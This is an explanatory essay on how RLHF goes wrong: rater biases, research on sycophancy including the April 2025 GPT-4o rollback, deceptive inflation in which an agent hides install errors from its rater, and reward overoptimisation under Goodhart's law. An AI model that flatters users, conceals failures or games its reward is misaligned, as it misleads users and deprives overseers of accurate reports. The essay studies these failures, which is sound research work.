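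A real batch of comparisons would mix these cases. If the bias affects one comparison in five, a single rater is right 64% of the time overall, and a majority of nine is right 77% of the time. Two panels of nine would agree on 78% of comparisons, against 57% for two single raters. A developer who switched to panels would see both accuracy and agreement rise, even though the labels on the biased fifth had become less accurate.

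Developers get some of this averaging even when only one contractor judges each pair, as in most of the InstructGPT comparisons. Fitting a reward model to thousands of choices reduces the effect of random mistakes, but the model still learns a shared bias, like the one in the Linda experiment, because that bias follows a pattern.

The bias may not show up as a poor fit. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers raters who give a fixed bonus to answers in a familiar format. Suppose the better of two answers deserves a score 0.85 higher. With no bonus, raters pick it 70% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the worse answer gets a bonus of 1.25, the better one trails by 0.40 and raters pick it only 40% of the time. A reward model that scores answers by quality plus bonus predicts these rates exactly, so checking it against more choices by the same people would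 not reveal the bias. The developer needs an outside check, such as questions with known answers or raters who don't share the bias.

### Length, confidence and persuasive writing

People short of time judge answers by features that are quick to check. Xing lists fluency, length, format and confidence, and cites earlier work in which reward models had learned patterns such as length. This evidence is indirect because it comes from models fitted to people's choices. The effect of length is also hard to isolate, since longer answers often contain more of what the user needs.

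Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a well-written falsehood can be preferred to the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared replies that gave a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, or a convincing defence of the misconception. To make the defence as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

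The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the convincing falsehood above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. The explanation evidently made a large difference, but the replies differed in length, detail and confidence all at once, so this test can't show how much each of these matters.

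Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers the explained correction next to the falsehood. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes show that a well-written falsehood can persuade even people who have no personal reason to want it confirmed.

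### Agreement in the preference data

When an answer is sycophantic, the user also has a motive to rate it highly, because they would like it to be true. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants for sycophancy, all trained partly on human feedback by Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. The assistants gave an argument more favourable feedback if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%.

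These assistants are long out of date. The researchers also looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out comparisons correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

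A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test cases. They then applied it to three collections of human choices, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had sampled.

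| Data | Who chose | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable answer, but often because agreement was right. When users made valid factual claims, the gap in favour of agreement was over 14 points in the first two collections. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred resistance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that raters like flattery and models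 learn to supply it. They add that a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, even when the user is wrong.

Training can also exaggerate a weak preference, as in the earlier example of raters who split 60/40. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. However, real answers differ in many ways, and raters also reward accuracy.

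### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.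 In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the behaviour worse.

This is the company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it does not describe retraining the model without the thumbs data to see whether the sycophancy went away. The explanation is plausible, but how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and no test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the satisfied users, who outnumbered the uneasy experts. But as with InstructGPT, the user trial relied on the same kind of approval as the training. If users share a liking for agreeable answers, a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting the error.

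By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how an answer feels within moments of reading it, so the man with the café would give his rating months before the cash ran out.

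### When the answer is about the user

The strongest evidence that people reward flattery comes from a study of advice about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 widely used models approve of what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

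The 49% figure combines three sets of prompts. On general advice questions, the models' approval rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected only posts where readers had said yes, so the human approval rate is zero, while the models took the author's side in 51% of cases. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful actions in the third set, which included lying and forging a signature. The 49% appears to be the average of these three numbers, which would make it a gap in percentage points and not a ratio. The approval rates on general advice and harmful actions leave out answers that took no explicit position.

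Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

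People who got the sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. These effects did not differ significantly between warm and machine-like replies, or between participants told that a person had written the reply and those told that an AI system had.

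The same participants had a modest but clear preference for the sycophantic replies, even though those replies made them less willing to put things right. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, a news report on the study, says they rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. An earlier version of the study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports a quality gap on a seven-point scale of 0.64 points for imagined disputes (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.97) and 0.46 for real ones (0.27 to 0.66).

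Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the study compares the ratings of two groups. This resembles thumbs-up data more than the side-by-side comparisons of standard RLHF. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, and a rater who saw both replies might notice the omission. The study also lacked a truly neutral reply, as The Decoder points out, so participants may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding praise.

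Who does the rating may matter as much as the format. A ChatGPT user rating advice about his own quarrel has a stake in the verdict that a contractor would not have. The Meta results are consistent with this, since real users in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than crowdworkers playing the role of a user. But the two datasets also differ in their models, prompts and instructions, so the raters' stake is only one possible explanation.

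### What has reduced sycophancy

OpenAI stopped the April behaviour by going back to an older model. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler fix to the reward model. They began each conversation it scored with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When they generated up to 32 answers to a prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, this version consistently chose less sycophantic answers than the unmodified reward model. The reward model could evidently detect more sycophancy than it normally penalised.

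The modified reward model did only somewhat better than the ordinary one on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had each reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a language model told to be sycophantic. About 75% of the ordinary reward model's picks were still sycophantic, against 25% for an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so perfect comparisons would not have removed every cause.

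The judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge and varied whether the judge's criteria stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria that stressed these values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. This shows that well-meant criteria can encourage sycophancy, but the researchers chose values likely to have this effect, so it doesn't show that such criteria usually do.

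For models already in use, information about the user makes a larger difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. A conversation that revealed somebody else's personality also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy somewhat by withholding personal details when a question has a factual answer, though those details help when the right answer depends on the person. The researchers recommend improving the training data by recruiting more representative raters and checking that rewards for agreement are not concentrated on claims that need correcting.

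### What the rater cannot see

In an early case of hidden information, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Instead, it moved between the ball and the camera, which made it look as if it was grasping the ball, and the people judging the video rewarded it. Their conclusion was reasonable given what they saw, and a hundred more people watching the same video would probably have agreed. A second camera would have shown that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

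*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions the robot hand as a forerunner of a problem with AI assistants. Someone who asks a chatbot to search the web sees its answer but not the pages it read, and can still give the answer a thumbs-up. The paper models such a rater mathematically.

In their model, each possible course of events s has a true value G(s). The rater sees only some trace of the events, such as a log file, and considers what might have produced it. The rater then values the trace at

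G_obs(s) = the average of G over the events that could lie behind the trace, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is

and chooses between two traces by the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgements of the events themselves. It therefore learns the apparent value G_obs and trains the policy to maximise that instead of G. When the apparent value is too high, the difference is an overestimation error, and when it is too low, an underestimation error.

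Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults by comparing a policy with one that is truly best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy but delivers less true value. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

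Both faults can occur in the same example. An AI agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. If CUDA installs correctly, the total is 11 points, and if it fails, the total is −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes having errors hidden. The log of a hidden failure shows only the driver installation, as it would if the agent had stopped there.

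Suppose first that CUDA installs correctly half the time, and that a rater who sees the short log considers a hidden failure and an early stop equally likely. The rater values the short log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, and an open failure at −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 points but leaves the user 1 point worse off.

In the other case, CUDA installs correctly only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure.

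| What the agent does after the driver | True value, 50% success and 50% suspicion | Apparent value | True value, 10% success and 90% suspicion | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA, shows errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Installs CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

(Bold marks the highest number in each column.) With the trusting rater, the best policy is to install CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates that policy by 1.5 points on average. With the suspicious rater, the agent should stop, because the CUDA installation will probably fail, but RLHF selects an open attempt to install it. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid appearing to hide something. Lang and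 colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked and leaves no time to plan next steps.

They also prove that when events completely determine what the rater sees, RLHF can select a policy that is not truly best only if that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. These faults are measured against any best policy that RLHF would reject.

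Telling raters to be more suspicious helps only sometimes. In the example, if CUDA installs correctly more than one time in three, a rater who is over 83% sure that a short log hides a failure will steer the agent to the honest policy. If it installs correctly less often, no level of suspicion will lead the agent to stop. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it produces the same log as stopping when the installation fails and an impressive one when it succeeds.

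Lang and colleagues also tested a version of RLHF that takes the rater's beliefs into account. In four simulated settings, including these two, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The modified version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed with the trusting rater because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons of logs can't show whether the rater would object to the suppression.

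The modified version also relied on exact knowledge of what the rater believed about each log, which no developer has. Working out what a real person believes about complicated software would be far harder. Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives. Developers could combine a few expensive judgements from fully informed raters with many cheap ones, or they could let raters question the model about what it did. Questioning works only if the model's answers are reliable, and ensuring that is an unsolved problem.

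### Close answers and hidden differences

Raters can split 50/50 even when one answer is much worse than the other. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. If the difference is hidden, finding the evidence takes effort, for example when a false statement sits in the middle of a fluent paragraph. Xing's raters could find the evidence if they spent more effort, whereas Lang and colleagues' raters lack it altogether.

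His model changes the choice formula in two ways:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + k × gap)))

The gap is how much better A is than B on careful reflection. The number k again measures how reliably people pick what they value more, but it now varies between comparisons, depending on how much attention people pay to the difference. The number d represents influences unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first or stands out more.

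When d is zero, the choice depends only on k times the gap. Raters choose the better answer 52.5% of the time both when two answers differ by 0.1 and raters pay full attention (k = 1), and when the answers differ by 2 but raters barely notice the difference (k = 0.05). Collecting more choices therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Standard training assumes that attention is the same everywhere, so it gives the two answers nearly equal scores in both cases. This does little harm when the answers are close, but when the difference is hidden, training does almost nothing to steer the policy away from the worse answer.

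If raters notice the difference even slightly, enough of them can in principle find the better answer, but if k is zero, no number is enough. When each choice has a 52.5% chance of being right, a formula that Xing derives gives a minimum of 325 independent choices to identify the better answer with at most a 5% chance of error. If raters could see the gap of 2 clearly, each would be right 88% of the time, and a majority of three would be wrong only about 4% of the time. Helping raters notice the difference would therefore do far more here than hiring another 300 of them.

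Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most raters prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose three answers A, B and C deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, because A's advantages are hard to see. They prefer B to C 88% of the time, because C has an obvious flaw that B lacks. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained equally on all three pairs scores B about 0.12 higher than A. The model gives each answer a single score to fit all the choices, and B's clear win over C affects those scores more than A's narrow win over B.

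Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena. If one score per model explained the votes, the strength of preference for one model over another would add up consistently around any loop of comparisons. The inconsistent part was 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone would be expected to produce 2.5%, and would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But the votes combine many people and many kinds of question, which could produce the same pattern even if every voter paid attention. The excess was also no longer statistically significant when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model.

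He suggests recording how long raters take. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken revealed a little about the size of the difference, which a single choice barely revealed at all. The difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', so attention or skill varied widely even in a simple task.

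Nobody had hidden anything in that experiment, though. A rater who misses a false statement might choose quickly and confidently, so a short response time would not rule out a hidden difference. A more direct check is to give raters more time or information on a sample of evenly split comparisons. The split should stay near 50/50 if the answers are close in quality, and move away from it if the raters had been missing something.

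## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned reward

Even with perfect raters, the reward model would make errors, because it has to extrapolate from a limited number of comparisons. It scores some answers too high and others too low. In an ordinary sample of answers these errors largely cancel out, so the reward model can predict people's choices well on average. But training changes the sample by making high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

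*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This might barely lower the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons in which few answers apologise, but a policy trained against it can raise its score by apologising all the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists other typical results: answers that are repetitive, far too long or exaggerated in style, which score well but people judge poor.

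### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is a later paraphrase. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

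| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors in the measurement | The student with the top exam mark is probably good, but also had some luck |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down at extreme values | Answers of 300 words are better than answers of 100, but answers of 3,000 words are worse |
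| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | In a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The forms of Goodhart's law often occur together. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to score length. The policy can then pad its answers without adding information, which is the causal form, and can make them longer than any answer in the comparisons, which is the extremal form.

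The regressional form is the mildest, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for it. Suppose the score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. Then, on average,

true gain = apparent gain × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points better. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, the answer is only 1 point better. However, an answer that scores 5 is still better on average than one that scores 4. If this were the only problem, training harder would always help, just by less than the score suggests. A fall in true reward must have another cause.

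### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking true quality during training would normally require many new human judgements at every stage. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. A tenth of these comparisons were kept for testing, and the rest were used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

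They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but the answers that users receive still come from a different distribution. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the chosen answers gives the KL divergence from the starting policy:

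KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score R closely followed

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

where a describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Both numbers depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

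The table works through the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.2. These values are only for illustration.

| n | KL (nats) | d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

True reward rises to a peak of 1.25 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Choosing among just four answers achieves more than half of the peak gain. Beyond 1,400 answers, the result gets worse, but only slowly. The whole gain would be lost only at 200 billion answers, which is more than any developer could afford to generate.

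Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than best-of-n. Its formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, true reward peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and reaches zero at about 55 nats. The formula is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement. The same KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

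### What made a reward model a better target

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. As they grew, b fell smoothly, while a stayed about the same in reinforcement learning. The peak therefore came later and was higher. In the best-of-n example, halving b to 0.1 would double the peak reward to 2.5 and move the peak from d = 2.5 to d = 5.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

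A larger policy, however, did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues expected a 6-billion-parameter policy to exploit the proxy faster than one with 1.2 billion. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but they tested only two sizes. They also thought these models were too weak for adversarial behaviour, in which a policy actively manipulates its reward model, and warned that the formulas might fail for more capable models.

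"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that the regressional form of Goodhart's law explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the beginning, and that the extremal form is mainly responsible for the gold score's later fall. As the policy moves away from its starting point, it produces answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not separate the two causes.

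The design's main limit is that the gold model's labels contain no human errors. Its score is the truth by definition, so the experiment measures only the damage from a proxy that imitates those labels imperfectly. If people had supplied the labels, the proxy would also have learned their shared biases, such as a preference for agreement, and part of any rise in the "true" reward could have been a rise in flattery. The gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make similar mistakes, which would make the proxies look better than they are.

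### When the KL penalty fails

Gao and colleagues found that in their setting the KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping the training early. With a stronger penalty, the policy stopped diverging from its starting point sooner. At any given KL divergence, the stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

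Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that keeping the policy close to where it started does not help with some kinds of error. Whether it helps depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of an error larger than t falls at least as fast as some exponential. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential, so huge errors are rare but still common enough that keeping the policy close does not help.

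Suppose a policy changes so that a fraction 10/t of its answers have errors larger than t points. This raises its average score by at least about 10 points, since 10/t × t = 10. The table shows how far the policy must move to do this if the original probability of such errors was 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) or exp(−t) (light-tailed).

| Size of error, t | Share of answers after the change | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
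|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a penalty weight of β = 2, gaining 10 points of reward in the light-tailed case would add about 20 points of penalty, a net loss. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can gain the same 10 points with a penalty of only 0.3 by giving an absurdly overrated answer once in every hundred. If it gives an even more overrated answer once in every 100,000, the penalty is almost zero. Its other answers are the same as before, so the score is much higher but users are no better off.

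Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the starting one. If instead the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit, provided that better answers always exist. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward has, the score becomes negatively correlated with the true reward among the highest-scoring answers.

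These proofs show that bad policies exist but don't establish that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of them. When the larger one scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the scores were roughly normally distributed. The evidence from random strings of text was less clear. They also used an automated search to find text that the reward model overrated, but a policy that produced the best example 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the original model to gain about 0.02 points of reward. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so more extreme errors might exist.

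If reward models are light-tailed, the fall in true reward in Gao's experiments is puzzling. Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on the quality of the answer. In their example, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for middling answers, those within 1 point of average, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The score is right on average at every level of quality. Yet an answer that scores 8 is almost certainly a middling one with a large error, because answers with a true reward of 8 are far rarer. Raising the minimum score for selection from 1 to 3 therefore lowers the average true reward of the selected answers from about 0.7 to about 0.3.

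### Why accuracy is a poor guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy measures how often the scores are wrong on typical pairs, but the outcome of training depends on which answers the reward model overrates and by how much.

Suppose a reward model ranks ordinary answers perfectly and gives them scores close to 0. One in 10,000 answers from the starting policy is worthless, but the reward model scores it 10. The reward model is still at least 99.98% accurate on random pairs of answers. Yet training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of a worthless answer by exp(10), or about 22,000, according to the formula for the optimal policy. The trained policy then gives worthless answers 69% of the time. With β = 0.5, it almost always gives them. With β = 2, it gives them only 1.5% of the time, but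 the stronger penalty would also limit any real improvement.

Theorists measure the harm as regret, the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the trained one. If ordinary answers are worth 1 and worthless ones 0, regret at β = 1 is about 0.69. Making the overrated answers rarer would improve the reward model's accuracy, but regret could stay the same if the model scored those answers slightly higher. A low average error on the starting policy's answers therefore does not guarantee low regret after training, unless something also limits how much the policy can change or how large the errors can be.

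Experiments have found a similar gap between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained policies in a synthetic setting and found only a weak positive correlation between the two. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The way the researchers measured accuracy also greatly affected how well it predicted policy quality.

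*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the language models that did best on tests of relevance, factuality and completeness were trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Other AI models judged these tests, so the evidence is weaker than human ratings would be. The result also doesn't mean that developers should want less accurate reward models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) concludes more modestly, from earlier experiments, that accuracy alone may not indicate how useful a reward model will be in training.

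### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons, so it has no separate reward model to exploit. To test whether the problem still arises, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

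With all three methods, as the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from their starting point, GPT-4 preferred their summaries more often at first and then less often. With weak penalties, the policies were typically at their best after training on only a quarter of the data, and then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it, and with IPO it overoptimised little or not at all.

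The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, though a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. As with separate reward models, accuracy was a poor guide to summary quality. Among models of the same size, policies whose implicit rewards better predicted people's choices did not clearly write better summaries.

DPO-type methods have the problem partly because comparisons provide little information about answers that nobody compared. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and no rater sees C. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their new probabilities. A policy that gives A and B half the time each therefore has the same loss as one that gives each 1% of the time and C the remaining 98%, whether C is excellent or nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues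 also trained small networks on a simulated task with a single comparison, and all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

GPT-4's judgement only approximates true quality, and these models were small even by 2024 standards. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of later work, calls overoptimisation "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

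### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but did not determine how much further a developer could safely optimise with them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) address this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a simple model in which optimisation means picking the best answer from a pool.

The true rewards of the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws and 4.3 for 10,000. A set of M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about any others. If a fraction p of all answers is suitable for a given prompt, and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, then

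true gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

If K is smaller than the logarithm, the policy could improve by moving further. If the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons limit the gain, and moving further only adds a risk of overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues also proved that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve a gain of the same order as this limit even when raters make random mistakes.

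They conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, the gain with 100,000 comparisons is at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a budget above 7.6 nats is of no use. With a million comparisons, the maximum gain is 4.5 standard deviations and the useful budget is 9.9 nats. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats. A developer using best-of-n could increase n roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, but the returns would diminish quickly.

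To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Across the ten datasets in each setting, a curve based on √(log M) explained between 95% and 99% of the variation. The curve still fitted well when they randomly changed a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with a calculation that approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

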